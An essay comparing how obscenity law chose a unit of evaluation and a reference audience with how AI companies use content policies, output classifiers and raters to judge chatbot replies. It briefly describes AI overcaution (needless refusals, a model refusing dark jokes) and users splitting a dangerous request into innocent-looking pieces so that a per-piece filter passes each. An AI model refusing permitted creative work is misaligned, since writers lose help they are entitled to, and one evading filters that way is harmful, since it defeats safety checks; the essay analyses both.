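# Excerpt or whole work, and by whose standards: what obscenity law teaches about judging AI outputs

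## Two questions behind every judgment of offensive material

Obscenity law lets a state ban certain sexual material outright. For about a century, courts in Britain and the United States argued over how much of a book they must weigh before condemning it, and whose reactions to the book count. Companies that run AI chatbots face both questions when they decide what their models may write. They answer them in policy documents and software settings, without a trial, and for far more text than any court will review.

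A novelist asks a chatbot for a chapter about a soldier who joins in a massacre and cannot live with it afterwards. One of the chapter's sixty paragraphs describes the killing in close detail. A filter scores that paragraph alone and rates it high for gore, but a person who read the whole chapter might call it an argument against war. Under Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, the chatbot should avoid "sensational, shocking, or gratuitous violence, whether real or fictional", such as excessive blood, though context matters, including artistic uses. The filter and the reader can reach different results under this policy because violence is gratuitous when it serves no purpose in the larger work, and nobody can tell that from one paragraph.

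The *unit of evaluation* is the stretch of material that receives a single verdict. It can be a word, a passage, a chatbot's reply, a whole conversation or a whole book. The *reference audience* is the group of people whose reactions decide the verdict. A judge who has decided to evaluate the full chapter still has to choose a reference audience, because the massacre might leave a reader of war novels unmoved and give a twelve-year-old nightmares.

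### How a court reaches a verdict

Obscenity is a narrow category. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which guarantees freedom of speech, protects most pornography. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Obscenity and Indecency*, material must at least show "hard core" sexual conduct in a patently offensive way before a court can call it obscene. Governments may regulate when and where people sell or show other pornography, but may not ban it. Violence alone does not count, so no American prosecutor could charge the novelist's massacre as obscene. AI companies police a much wider range of material, including gore, slurs and instructions for making weapons as well as sex.

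In an American obscenity trial, the judge explains the legal test and the jury applies it to the material. Where there is no jury, the judge does both. Since 1973 the test has come from *Miller v. California*. Chief Justice Warren Burger called its three parts "guidelines" for jurors, as David Hudson notes in the First Amendment Encyclopedia. If a defendant loses and appeals, the appeal judges may overrule the jury on whether the material was explicit enough. The Supreme Court did this in *Jenkins v. Georgia*, which concerned *Carnal Knowledge*, a drama that follows two college roommates through their love affairs. The Court held that the film was not hard core, though it was full of sexual themes.

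These decision-makers can reach opposite results on the same film. *Do You Know It When You See It?*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, describes how several courts treated the pornographic comedy *Deep Throat*. A New York judge condemned it, but juries in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, and Binghamton, New York, cleared it. A federal appeals court found it obscene, partly because the sex scenes "dominate the film in depiction and running time", which a court can judge only by considering the whole film.

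The Department of Justice's *Citizen's Guide To U.S. Federal Law On Obscenity* lists fines and up to five years in prison for selling or distributing obscene material online, and up to ten years for knowingly sending it to a child under sixteen. The people who sell or send the work are punished, and other sellers can take the guilty verdict as a warning. In 2018, Hudson thought federal prosecutions had waned over the previous decade, though states continued to bring their own.

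### How an AI company reaches one

An AI company begins with a *content policy*, its written rules on what its model may produce. OpenAI's main policy document is the *Model Spec*, which it revised in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls it a public description of how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has *Claude’s Constitution* (2026). OpenAI compares its document to law in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), noting that a written constitution cannot anticipate every case and that real governments also need rulings to settle the messy ones. The exceptions in content policies also resemble those in obscenity law. Google counts educational, documentary, artistic and scientific uses in a text's favour, while American courts ask about literary, artistic, political and scientific value.

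The company then trains the model towards the policy, which makes the model the first decision-maker. When it receives the novelist's request, it may write the chapter, write a milder one or decline. Training does not guarantee that the model will follow the policy. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic calls its constitution a crucial part of training but concedes that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it. One reason, according to OpenAI, is that real use includes many odd situations that no training process can cover.

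A separate program called an *output classifier* often scores a model's text for harm and can block or flag it. Engineers commonly build and test these programs with labels from *raters*, people paid by a company to mark sample texts as acceptable or not. OpenAI, Meta and Google each offer such a moderation system. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran all three on real therapy sessions to see how much of the talk they would flag as undesirable. Therapy is a good test because patients have to talk about grim things.

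The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on an older model that could hold spoken conversations, describes a moderation program that checked transcripts of the user's and the model's speech and blocked the reply if it detected potentially harmful language in either. OpenAI also measured errors in both directions. On text, the model scored 0.95 for avoiding unsafe replies but only 0.81 for avoiding needless refusals. These two kinds of error resemble wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions, which courts can seldom count.

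Both of the old questions apply to how companies test their models today. The headings in OpenAI's October safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), include a separate evaluation for users under eighteen, which changes the audience. They also include one for attacks that a user spreads over several turns of a conversation, where a single reply would be too small a unit to judge.

A rater is probably the closest thing in this system to a juror, but the resemblance is loose. A rater labels many items instead of deciding a single case as a juror does, and has no say in which later replies those labels help to block.

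### A simple notation

Let *s*(*p*, *r*) be how offensive passage *p* is to reader *r*, on a scale from 0 to 100, and let *t* be the threshold above which the judge condemns. The strictest rule searches for the worst pairing of passage and reader:

condemn if the highest *s*(*p*, *r*), over all passages and all readers, is above *t*.

The Hicklin test, which English judges laid down in 1868, comes close to this. It asked about the effect on people open to corruption, and one obscene part was enough to condemn the work. The later American rule gives the whole work *w* a single score, *S*(*w*, *a*), where *a* is the average adult:

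condemn if *S*(*w*, *a*) is above *t*.

The capital *S* is there because nobody can calculate the score of a whole work from the scores of its passages. Two courts disagreed, for example, about *I Am Curious (Yellow)*, a Swedish film that mixed sex with politics. *Do You Know It When You See It?* recounts that Maryland's highest court found the film's intellectual side "strained and contrived" and treated it as a cover for the sex. A federal appeals court accepted that the film tried to present ideas artistically, and cleared it. The courts could have agreed on how explicit every scene was and still disagreed about the film as a whole.

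The notation also simplifies the law by combining offensiveness and serious value, which American law considers separately, into one number. It treats the average adult as a statistical mean, but jurors imagine that person rather than calculate an average from a survey.

Still, the notation shows that unit and audience are separate settings. A judge can change one without changing the other, which gives four combinations. Suppose the threshold is 50, and the massacre paragraph scores 90 for the most susceptible reader and 60 for the average adult, while the full chapter scores 65 and 30.

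| Unit | Reference audience | Score that decides | Verdict on the chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst passage | Most susceptible reader | 90 | Condemned |
| Worst passage | Average adult | 60 | Condemned |
| Whole chapter | Most susceptible reader | 65 | Condemned |
| Whole chapter | Average adult | 30 | Cleared |

With the threshold at 62, the verdict would depend only on the audience. The chapter would fail for the most susceptible reader and pass for the average adult, whichever unit the judge used.

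The two mixed combinations are realistic. A classifier that scores each paragraph separately and was trained on labels from ordinary adults combines the passage with the average reader. A school board that reads a whole novel and then asks how it would affect a twelve-year-old combines the whole work with a susceptible reader. Federal law already changes the audience in this way for some purposes. According to the Department of Justice, the standard for material harmful to minors includes whether it lacks serious value for minors, so a work that has serious value for adults could still count as harmful to minors.

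If a rule judges a work by its highest-scoring passage, adding a passage can raise the score but never lower it. A long work is therefore more likely to be judged offensive than a short one, however good the extra pages are. False flags also become more likely with length. If a filter wrongly flags one harmless paragraph in a hundred, and the errors are independent, a harmless chapter of sixty paragraphs has about a 45 percent chance of at least one flag. For a novel of two thousand paragraphs, a flag is close to certain. Adding readers has the same effect if the rule goes by the most easily shocked one, since each new reader may be more easily shocked than all the others.

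The unit being judged can also be smaller than a passage. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) describes an early OpenAI filter that put a warning on a generated text containing the word "lesbian", although the statement as a whole was positive.

The *excerpt rule* condemns a work for one bad passage, while the *whole-work rule* judges the work's overall effect. The excerpt rule is stricter only when the whole is never worse than its worst part. That is usually the case for a novel, where context tends to soften a passage, but not when someone splits a dangerous request into pieces that each look innocent. Anthropic warns of users who try this, and a filter that scores one piece at a time could pass every piece.

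### Where a chatbot's reply is unlike a book

A company's refusal is not a criminal penalty, and anyone applying lessons from obscenity trials to chatbots has to account for that difference. *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author* (Keverenge, 2026) reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's chatbot had begun to decline requests for a famous author's exact style. When a user asked for an opening scene in the style of Stephen King, the chatbot offered an original piece built on "small-town dread". The reason was probably copyright rather than offence, but, as is typical, the user loses one service and can try another. Anthropic wants Claude to tell users what it cannot help with so that they can look elsewhere.

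One could argue from this that a company may use a cruder rule than a court, because its mistakes do less harm. But the company writes the rule, applies it and decides whether to change it, and no jury hears the novelist's case. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude never to regard an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, and lists creative value among the things a refusal can sacrifice.

An AI's reply has only one reader at first, the person who asked for it. A publisher prints the same book for everyone, so a court has to imagine who might read it. A novelist who asks a model for a massacre scene can delete it. A comedian interviewed for *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), a study of comedians who tried writing with language models, argued against moderation on similar grounds, saying that writers moderate themselves and will not use the bad material. Another participant could not get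 dark jokes from a model and thought it had treated the request as a sign of suicide risk, which would mean it had misjudged who was asking.

But the model often cannot tell who is asking, and many people send it nearly the same words. Anthropic suggests imagining that 1,000 different users sent one message, which makes Claude's answers "more like policies than individual choices". On this approach, some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would do harm. Others are fine even if most senders mean badly, because the possible harm is small. The rule for the dangerous tasks is close to the strictest rule in the notation, except that it is set by the most dangerous requester instead of the most susceptible reader. So although each reply has a single reader, a general rule for replies can still depend on everyone who might send the request.

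Lastly, a reply is not yet a whole work while the model is writing it. A language model produces text a small piece at a time, and many chatbots show the words as they come. A filter that acts halfway through the massacre cannot take the soldier's remorse into account, because the model has not written it yet. If the company waits for the end, it can judge the complete reply, but it must either hold the text back until then or remove words the user has already seen. One user of Google's AI Studio, a tool for trying out the company's models, complained about such removals in a forum thread titled *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, saying that the filter had begun to erase full responses where it used to stop the model partway. That is one customer's account, but any company that filters live text has to choose among these options. Even a complete reply may be only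 part of the work, since the novelist can ask for the next chapter.

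## The Hicklin test of 1868 and conviction by excerpt

The pamphlet that gave rise to the Hicklin test was a collection of excerpts. *The Confessional Unmasked* printed passages from Catholic manuals for priests beside an English translation, with hostile comments, to show that confession corrupted women. According to Mullin's *Unmasking The Confessional Unmasked* (2018), its seventy-six pages start drily, with the secrecy of confession, and end with detailed questions about the sex lives of married couples. The Protestant Electoral Union, a small group, sold tens of thousands of copies. Its lecturer, William Murphy, read from the pamphlet at public meetings, several of which set off riots.

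Henry Scott, a metal broker in Wolverhampton, sold between two and three thousand copies at cost, a shilling each. In March 1867 Benjamin Hicklin, a local magistrate, ordered the destruction of about 250 copies that police had taken from Scott. Scott appealed to John Powell, the town's recorder (a part-time judge), who reversed the order because Scott had meant no harm. On 29 April 1868 the Court of Queen's Bench in London restored the destruction order. The test is named after Hicklin, but Lord Chief Justice Alexander Cockburn wrote it. In some popular accounts, Hicklin is wrongly described as the judge who ruled for Scott.

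### Why a good purpose was no defence

Under the Obscene Publications Act of 1857, magistrates could destroy a work only if selling it would be a crime. Scott's lawyer conceded that the pamphlet was obscene but argued that Scott had committed no crime, because he honestly wanted to expose the confessional. The Act's history gave this argument some support, since Lord Campbell, who designed the Act, had told Parliament that it would cover only works written for the single purpose of corrupting the young.

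Cockburn replied that people intend the natural consequences of what they do. Scott knew what the pamphlet contained and sold it to anyone who asked, so the law would treat him as intending its effect on readers, whatever else he hoped to achieve. *A Tendency to Deprave and Corrupt* (Gillers, 2007), a history of these cases, quotes another of the judges, Colin Blackburn, who compared the case to one in which a man had supplied bad bread to an institution where children would eat it. The court there did not need proof that he wanted to make them ill.

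Cockburn also thought the pamphlet could do very little good. He guessed that 999 in every 1,000 readers would never be at risk of becoming Catholics. Justice John Mellor hesitated more. He accepted that the confessional was a fair subject for debate and that its critics had to quote something, but he thought Scott had quoted far more than the argument required.

The Union's allies kept complaining. In 1877 George Whalley, a member of Parliament who had once waved the pamphlet in the House of Commons, asked the government to restore Campbell's limit. The Attorney General refused, saying that the law aimed to keep people's minds from pollution and "is not careful to consider the motives of the polluter" (*HC Deb 26 June 1877 vol 235 cc258-9*, in Hansard, the official record of Parliament).

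### Why the susceptible reader set the standard

Cockburn's test was whether "the tendency of the matter charged as obscenity is to deprave and corrupt" people "whose minds are open to such immoral influences", if the publication might fall into their hands. He was concerned mainly about the young, though he thought the pamphlet would also give older people impure thoughts. If obscenity spreads harm as bad food does, it makes sense to judge it by its effect on the people it would hurt most easily, even if others would be unharmed.

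The test also required that the susceptible reader be someone who might get hold of the work. Cockburn stressed that the pamphlet was sold on street corners to young and old. He said that a medical book with explicit illustrations could be lawful in the hands of those who needed it, even though it would be unlawful to display the same pictures to passing boys and girls. As Gillers points out, American courts mostly copied the one-sentence test and ignored how Scott had distributed the pamphlet. They then judged even books that few children would ever see by their effect on a child.

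An American judge offered a different defence of this standard in the 1870s, at the trial of Ezra Heywood, a campaigner against marriage. He told the jury that some men and women are so pure that nothing would give them an impure thought, so under any other standard "probably no book would be obscene". But he considered only the most and least easily corrupted readers, and left out the average adult, whom later courts chose as the standard.

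### How much of the excerpt rule is in Hicklin

When the US Supreme Court rejected the Hicklin test in *Roth v. United States* (1957), it described the test as judging obscenity by "the effect of isolated passages upon the most susceptible persons". Cockburn's opinion supports the reference to susceptible persons, at least for a work on open sale, but gives much less support to the reference to isolated passages.

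Cockburn wrote only of "the matter charged" and did not say how much of a work that had to be. He did not need to, because Scott's lawyer had already conceded that the pamphlet was obscene. The court worked from a finding that about half of it was obscene. The judges therefore accepted that a pamphlet could be obscene even if half of it was not, but half a pamphlet is a much larger share of a work than one page of a novel. In the notation of the previous section, Cockburn chose the reader *r* and left open how to choose the passage *p*.

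Cockburn came closest to stating an excerpt rule when Scott's lawyer cited Chaucer, Dryden, Shelley and Byron. Cockburn answered that many of those works might possibly have been open to prosecution too. A later judge could read this as a hint that a few indecent lines were enough, but Cockburn did not decide the point.

The Union had itself taken the passages out of context, which also complicates any simple complaint about that practice. The same sentences had appeared in Latin manuals that few ordinary readers could follow. Cockburn thought gathering them into a series of paragraphs made the injury greater, and Mullin writes that the pamphlet "edited theology into erotica". A chatbot user can ask for the same kind of compilation, and a content policy that excused every sentence with a respectable source would allow it.

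The ruling did little to stop the pamphlet. The Union published the transcript of a debate in which Murphy had quoted some of the worst passages, and sold it for twopence, a sixth of the pamphlet's original price. By 1872, according to Mullin, many London bookshops were selling the full version again.

### Marked passages: Bennett and Rosen

The excerpt rule is plain in the 1879 New York trial of D. M. Bennett, a freethinker who had mailed a copy of Heywood's pamphlet *Cupid's Yokes*. The twenty-three-page pamphlet attacked marriage as a form of slavery for women and contained little explicit material. According to Blatchford's opinion on Bennett's challenge to the verdict, *United States v. Bennett*, the prosecutor put the whole pamphlet in evidence, read the jury the passages he had marked, and rested his case.

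The trial judge told the jurors that they could confine their attention to the marked passages, because they had to decide the case on those alone. He said that the pamphlet was obscene if any substantial part of it was, and that an idea could be obscene even in clean words. The jury convicted, and Bennett was sentenced to thirteen months. Judge Samuel Blatchford and his colleagues approved the instructions, citing Hicklin as their main authority, although Cockburn had laid down no such rule about marked passages.

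Court procedure made it convenient to judge a book by excerpts. Judges did not want obscene words in court records, so prosecutors could give a book's title in the indictment and state that its contents were too indecent to print. Bennett's lawyer objected that the prosecution had first identified the offending passages at trial. The judges answered that he could have asked for a list beforehand. Such a list tells a defendant which words to defend, but it also lets the prosecutor decide which parts of the book the jury will think about.

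Other courts copied the test. In 1891 a federal court in *United States v. Harmon* quoted Hicklin and Bennett to define obscenity. The Supreme Court followed in *Rosen v. United States* (1896). Lew Rosen had mailed a paper with pictures of women partly hidden under lampblack, soot that the buyer could rub off with a piece of bread. The trial judge had given the jury a version of the Hicklin test, and the Supreme Court held that Rosen was not entitled to a more generous one.

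Mullin dates the Supreme Court's adoption of Hicklin to this case, but the case is weaker authority on excerpts. Rosen's appeal was mainly about the wording of the indictment and what he had to know about the paper, so the justices did not have to decide whether the rest of a serious work could redeem its worst page.

### What the jury heard about *An American Tragedy*

Theodore Dreiser's novel *An American Tragedy* follows Clyde Griffiths, a poor, ambitious young man who plots to drown his pregnant lover and dies in the electric chair. In April 1927 Donald Friede, who worked for Dreiser's publisher, sold the two volumes to a Boston police lieutenant for five dollars to test the city's ban on the book. Prosecutors charged that the novel contained obscene language "manifestly tending to corrupt the morals of youth", and later added a list of page numbers.

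Pierce (1930), in *Commonwealth v. Friede*, the opinion of the state's highest court, sets out what the trial judge let the jury hear.

| Material | Ruling |
|---|---|
| The listed pages, all from the first volume | Allowed |
| The full chapters in which those pages appeared | Allowed |
| Parts of other chapters, including one in the second volume | Allowed, within limits |
| The rest of the first volume | Refused |
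| The second volume as a whole | Refused |
| Both volumes, to show how the story develops | Refused |
| A spoken account of the novel's theme | Refused |

This was milder than what happened to Bennett, because the jurors heard whole chapters and had some idea of what led up to each passage. But they were still deciding about the listed pages. The defence could not take them through the rest of the story, and they found Friede guilty.

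On appeal, Friede's lawyers argued that nobody could tell whether a book tended to corrupt the young unless the book was in evidence. The court disagreed, relying on its earlier decision in *Commonwealth v. Buckley*, in which the trial judge had told jurors that a book's purpose and "whole tone" made no difference if the listed pages were obscene. Justice Edward Pierce also gave practical reasons. The novel ran to 840 pages, too many to read to a jury. A witness's summary would depend on what that witness thought of censorship. A bookseller had no right to assume that a child who found the bad passages would keep reading until the tragic ending had weakened their effect.

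Pierce added that the story would lose nothing essential if Dreiser cut the passages. This is a judgment about the whole novel, and Pierce based it on "a careful reading" of all 840 pages. The jurors in Friede's trial never had the chance to compare the passages with the rest of the book.

### The case for judging by excerpt

In 1930, the court time needed to read a whole book was a serious objection. At three minutes a page, reading *An American Tragedy* aloud would take forty-two hours, and a city with many suspect books could not spend a week of court time on each. But jurors could have read it silently at home, which would have taken much less court time. The objection is weaker still for an AI company, because software can process a long novel far faster than any juror. Longer checks do cost more, though, and a company has to pay for them across a huge number of conversations.

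I think the rule was also predictable, but only in part. A publisher could go through a manuscript page by page and cut what looked dangerous, without guessing what a jury would make of the author's overall design. But the rule didn't settle which passages a jury would find obscene. Jurors had to imagine the reactions of people unlike themselves, with no expert witnesses to help them, and Gillers calls the results idiosyncratic.

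The Boston trial also suggests that local feeling could affect a verdict as much as the listed pages did. A few days earlier, opponents of censorship had staged a comic evening that included a sketch about a bookseller who refuses to sell Mother Goose. According to the American Booksellers Association, many Bostonians found the evening patronising, and the district attorney appealed to their resentment to win the verdict.

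Pierce's point about the child who stops reading is harder to answer. People do open books at random, and many look for the notorious pages, so they may never reach an ending that would soften what they read. This argument is strongest when children are likely to have the book and a single page could do the damage by itself. It is much weaker for a long, expensive novel that mostly adults buy.

The last argument is that a whole-work rule encourages authors to hide obscene passages in long, respectable books. The worry was reasonable, since the scholarly opening of *The Confessional Unmasked* gave cover to what followed. But someone who reads the whole work can notice that the serious part is only a cover, as Maryland's highest court believed it had with *I Am Curious (Yellow)*. These arguments still have some appeal, and several recent American laws on school libraries have returned to an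 excerpt test.

### Learned Hand's objection and the Halsey case

The best-known early criticism of the Hicklin test came from Learned Hand, then a federal trial judge, in *United States v. Kennerley* (1913). Prosecutors had charged the publisher Mitchell Kennerley with mailing *Hagar Revelly*, a novel about a young working woman in New York, and Kennerley asked Hand to dismiss the case. Hand applied the test and refused, because lower federal courts had accepted it for so long that he did not feel free to disregard it. A jury later acquitted Kennerley.

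Hand nevertheless wrote that the test suited mid-Victorian morals better than those of his own day. He doubted that Americans wanted to reduce their treatment of sex to "the standard of a child's library" for the sake of a few. He suggested that "obscene" should mark the community's current compromise between candour and shame. That standard would replace the most susceptible reader with someone closer to the average.

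He also connected the two halves of the rule, observing that the readers most open to corruption were the ones most likely to seek out the bad pages and forget how they fitted into the book. A judge who starts from the susceptible reader, rather than an ordinary adult, therefore has much more reason to judge the book by an excerpt, because the excerpt may be all that this reader looks at.

New York's highest court went further on excerpts in *Halsey v. New York Society for the Suppression of Vice* (1922). It had approved the Hicklin test in *People v. Muller* (1884), when it upheld a shop clerk's conviction for selling photographs of French paintings of nudes. But even then it remarked that illustrations proper in a medical book might become indecent if someone detached them and sold them alone.

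Raymond Halsey, also a bookshop clerk, sold a translation of *Mademoiselle de Maupin*, a nineteenth-century French novel by Théophile Gautier, to an agent of the Society, which had him prosecuted. After his acquittal he sued the Society for malicious prosecution and won. The Society appealed, and Judge William Andrews, writing for the majority, conceded that some of the novel's paragraphs might break the law if printed by themselves. He said the same of selections from Chaucer, Boccaccio and even the Bible. Andrews wrote that a court had to consider the book broadly as a whole, and he took account of what literary critics thought of Gautier, while the dissent cited Hicklin.

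Halsey sued for damages, and the question was whether the Society had sufficient grounds to prosecute him. The court did not declare the novel lawful in every circumstance. Still, Gillers notes that Hand, by then an appeals judge, concluded in 1936 that the New York court had in effect rejected Bennett.

None of this bound Massachusetts, where Friede lost his case eight years after Halsey won. But the state's legislature changed the law in 1930. When and Where in Boston's *Massachusetts obscenity law is modified* explains that officials could no longer ban a book for containing obscene passages, only for being obscene in itself. In 1950 the court that had upheld Friede's conviction cleared James M. Cain's novel *Serenade*. The majority in *Attorney General v. Book Named "Serenade"* acknowledged several sexual episodes but found that they did not dominate the book "when read as a whole". The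 judges still considered whether it tended to "deprave or corrupt", much as Cockburn had, but they applied that test to the entire novel.

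## Ulysses, condemned as a chapter in 1921 and cleared as a book in 1933

In 1921 three New York judges convicted two magazine editors for printing part of one chapter of James Joyce's novel *Ulysses*. In 1933 a federal judge in the same city read the whole novel, including that chapter, and allowed it into the country. The author and much of the text were the same, so the two cases are close to an experiment on whether judging the whole work instead of an excerpt changes the verdict, though a good deal else had changed by 1933.

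*Ulysses* follows Leopold Bloom, who sells advertising, around Dublin on a single day in June 1904. Joyce wrote much of it as a stream of consciousness, setting down his characters' thoughts as they occur, including those about sex. The last chapter is a monologue by Bloom's wife, Molly, as she lies half asleep. Joyce said it was probably the most obscene chapter in the book.

### An instalment on trial

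Margaret Anderson and Jane Heap, who edited a small literary magazine called *The Little Review*, began printing *Ulysses* in March 1918, while Joyce was still writing it. They published twenty-three instalments. The Post Office confiscated four issues, according to the Morgan Library & Museum's *Ulysses in the Little Review*.

The prosecution concerned the July–August 1920 issue, which had about sixteen pages of the "Nausicaa" episode. In it Bloom masturbates on a beach while he watches a young woman, Gerty MacDowell, lean back to see fireworks. The editors had mailed copies to possible subscribers, and one reached the daughter of a New York lawyer. As Gillers recounts, her father marked passages on four pages and sent the magazine to the district attorney, asking whether such writing could be confined to people who had chosen to buy it. The district attorney consulted John Sumner of the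 New York Society for the Suppression of Vice, who filed a complaint.

The charge rested on ten passages, according to the Dublin Review of Books' *The Trials of Ulysses* (2012). Together they would fill about two typed pages, much less than sixteen.

The editors' lawyer, John Quinn, disliked his clients and was certain they would lose. At a first hearing he argued that filth puts readers off sex, and that the court should consider the chapter's effect on the average man or woman. The magistrate replied that nobody could misunderstand what Bloom was doing, and sent the case to trial. Quinn then told the three trial judges that the writing was too obscure to corrupt anyone. One of his literary witnesses testified that the chapter revealed the subconscious in the manner of Freud, and a judge complained that the witness might as well be speaking Russian. Another judge tried to stop the prosecutor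 from reading the passages aloud in front of Anderson, until Quinn pointed out that she had published them. The court fined each editor $50, and the serialization ended.

Even judges who believed in the whole-work rule might have convicted in February 1921, because Joyce had not finished *Ulysses* and so, as Gillers puts it, the excerpt legally was the whole. Quinn had tried to move the case to a slower court, hoping the book would come out first. A novelist who asks a chatbot for one chapter at a time has the same difficulty, because the rest of the book may not exist yet.

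### A seizure by arrangement

Sylvia Beach, who ran a bookshop in Paris, published the finished novel in 1922. No American publisher would risk it until 1932, when Bennett Cerf of Random House hired the lawyer Morris Ernst. Random House was a young company and could not afford to print thousands of copies that a court might ban. Ernst set up a test case by having one copy shipped from Paris for Customs to seize under the Tariff Act of 1930, which banned the import of obscene books. The government sues the book itself in such a case, so Random House could lose only that copy, whereas Anderson and Heap had risked up to a year in jail.

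Ernst had Joyce's assistant paste favourable reviews into the copy so that they would be part of the evidence. He also wrote to tell Customs that the book was coming. According to *The Two Ulysses Trials* (Linder, 2020), the inspectors let it through anyway and Ernst had to take it back to the pier. Gillers doubts a similar story in Cerf's memoirs. Cerf set it on one of the hottest days in New York's history, but the temperature that day peaked at 69°F.

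The government's lawyer, Samuel Coleman, took months to read the novel and called it a masterpiece, but his office sued. Both sides gave up their right to a jury and agreed to treat the complete text as part of the government's complaint. By contrast, the Boston jury that convicted Friede never had most of Dreiser's novel in evidence. Ernst made sure the case went to Judge John Woolsey, who had already cleared a book about marriage for another of Ernst's clients.

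### How Woolsey reached his verdict

In *United States v. One Book Called Ulysses*, Woolsey (1933) described how he had examined the novel. He read it once from beginning to end, and the passages the government complained of several times. He also read other books about it. The task took up his spare time for many weeks.

Woolsey then asked why Joyce had written it. If an author wrote a book to exploit obscenity, he said, the court should condemn it without going further. He did not detect "the leer of the sensualist" in *Ulysses*. He thought Joyce was honestly trying to show how people think, and that leaving out their coarse words and sexual thoughts would have falsified the picture. He still agreed with Cockburn that an honest purpose was not enough to clear a book, though he let a bad purpose condemn one by itself.

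Courts defined obscene material as tending to stir the sex impulses or cause lustful thoughts. Woolsey's last step was to ask whether the whole book would do this to a person with "average sex instincts", whom he compared to the "reasonable man" in cases about accidents. He decided that the book might make a reader feel sick in many places but was nowhere an aphrodisiac.

Woolsey knew that a judge who tries to imagine an average person may imagine himself instead. So after making up his mind, he consulted two friends who had read the novel. He gave each the legal definition of obscenity and asked whether the book met it. Neither friend knew Woolsey's view or that he was consulting the other. Both said the book was not obscene.

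Keeping the two answers independent was a sensible precaution, but two people are a very small sample. Suppose that a share *q* of average readers would have called the book obscene. The chance that two readers picked at random would both clear it is

(1 − *q*)².

If half of all readers would have condemned the book, two readers chosen at random would both clear it a quarter of the time. Even if 77 percent would have condemned it, both would clear it about one time in twenty.

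Woolsey did not pick his two readers at random either. Gillers names the friends as Henry Seidel Canby, who edited the *Saturday Review of Literature*, and Charles E. Merrill Jr. Woolsey wrote that both men fitted his description of the average person, but he also valued their opinions on literature "most highly". The editor of a literary review is an odd choice of average reader. Woolsey asked no women, although at the hearing he had wondered whether Molly's monologue might corrupt a girl of eighteen or twenty. He told neither side about the friends, so the government's lawyers could not question them. Gillers notes that the rules for federal judges now forbid this.

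### The appeal and the dominant effect

The government appealed, and in August 1934 a federal appeals court upheld Woolsey's decision by two votes to one. Augustus Hand, joined by his cousin Learned Hand, wrote the majority opinion in *United States v. One Book Entitled Ulysses* (1934). He conceded that many long passages were obscene "under any fair definition of the word". He cleared the book anyway, because he thought a court should judge a book by its *dominant effect*, meaning the effect of the work as a whole. He found that the erotic passages in *Ulysses* were "submerged in the book as a whole" and that the reader was left mainly with pity and sorrow.

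Hand also named evidence that could help a court find a book's dominant effect. The first kind was the relevance of the disputed passages to the book's theme. He suggested that Molly's coarsest thoughts might be more necessary to her portrait than the bawdy lines in *Romeo and Juliet* are to the play. A court could also consider what "approved critics" thought of a modern book, or how well an old book's reputation had lasted, since a work rarely keeps a high reputation on obscenity alone.

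A book can fail the test of relevance and pass the test of dominance, or the reverse. One pointless sex scene in an eight-hundred-page novel about whaling is irrelevant but does not dominate the book. In a novel about a man obsessed with sex, every explicit scene may be relevant, and together they may dominate the book. Augustus Hand did not have to say which test mattered more, because he thought *Ulysses* passed both. Learned Hand told his colleagues in a private memorandum that he would almost always make relevance the test.

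Augustus Hand admitted that the Bennett decision conflicted with his ruling, and declared that it was no longer the law. He relied partly on a 1930 case in which his court had cleared a frank sex-education pamphlet even though it might arouse some readers. He thought sincere literature deserved the same protection as science but, as Gillers points out, did not explain why. His ruling did not bind courts elsewhere, and in 1951 a federal court in San Francisco still relied on the Hicklin test when it declared two of Henry Miller's novels obscene.

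### Manton's dissent

Judge Martin Manton listed thirty-three pages of *Ulysses* that he considered too indecent to quote even in a footnote. He thought anyone who read them would have to call the book obscene. Bennett's case had been the law in that court for over fifty years, and Manton saw no good reason to abandon it.

Manton's best argument was about whom the law should protect. Learned Hand had complained in *Kennerley* that the Hicklin test restricted everyone's reading to protect a few susceptible people. Manton replied that lovers of difficult literature are also a small group, so they should not set the standard either. He wrote that a literary person "can, or thinks he can, protect himself", and he believed Congress had passed the law to protect "the great mass of our people", including adolescents and the average "less sophisticated" reader.

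This exposes a weakness in the majority's reasoning. Critics can say whether a book is good, but Augustus Hand used their approval as evidence of its effect on ordinary readers, who may react differently. Few average readers finish *Ulysses*, and Ernst had argued that impressionable people would give up within a dozen pages. If he was right, those people would never experience the effect of the whole book, but they could still turn straight to Molly's monologue.

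Manton also answered the warning that his rule would ban Shakespeare. He noted that the Tariff Act allowed the Secretary of the Treasury to admit classics, and that Random House had not asked for this. But the exception was discretionary and covered only books imported for noncommercial purposes, so a publisher could not have relied on it to sell the novel.

The dissent is less persuasive where Manton lectured authors on their duty to console and purify. He also had no good reason to keep the book from adults who would read all of it and come to no harm, just because other people might read it badly. Hand thought this "would destroy much that is precious in order to benefit a few", though Manton would have said the few were the people who wanted *Ulysses*.

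### How good an experiment the two trials make

| | 1921 | 1933–34 |
|---|---|---|
| On trial | Two editors | One imported copy |
| Material | About sixteen pages of an unfinished novel | The complete novel |
| Law | New York ban that also covered "filthy" and "disgusting" matter | Federal ban on importing "obscene" books |
| Trial judges | Three, who showed little interest in Joyce | One, whom the defence had sought out |
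| Form | Cheap magazine, with some copies mailed unrequested | Book that Random House later sold for $3.50 |
| Evidence of merit | Two witnesses | Years of reviews and criticism |

Most of these differences helped the book in 1933. The wording of the law may have mattered a great deal, because Woolsey found *Ulysses* "disgusting" in many places, and New York's law covered disgusting matter. The form of publication mattered too, since people seldom get an expensive novel in the post without asking for it. Quinn's poor defence makes the two cases even harder to compare. Gillers thinks Quinn would have had a fair chance on appeal, but he never appealed.

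The text cleared in 1933 was more explicit than the one condemned in 1921, so milder writing cannot explain the different rulings. The Newberry, a Chicago library that holds a full run of the magazine, notes that Joyce revised the chapters heavily after they were serialized and often made them more obscene by the standards of the time. The complete novel also included Molly's monologue, which the 1921 judges had never seen.

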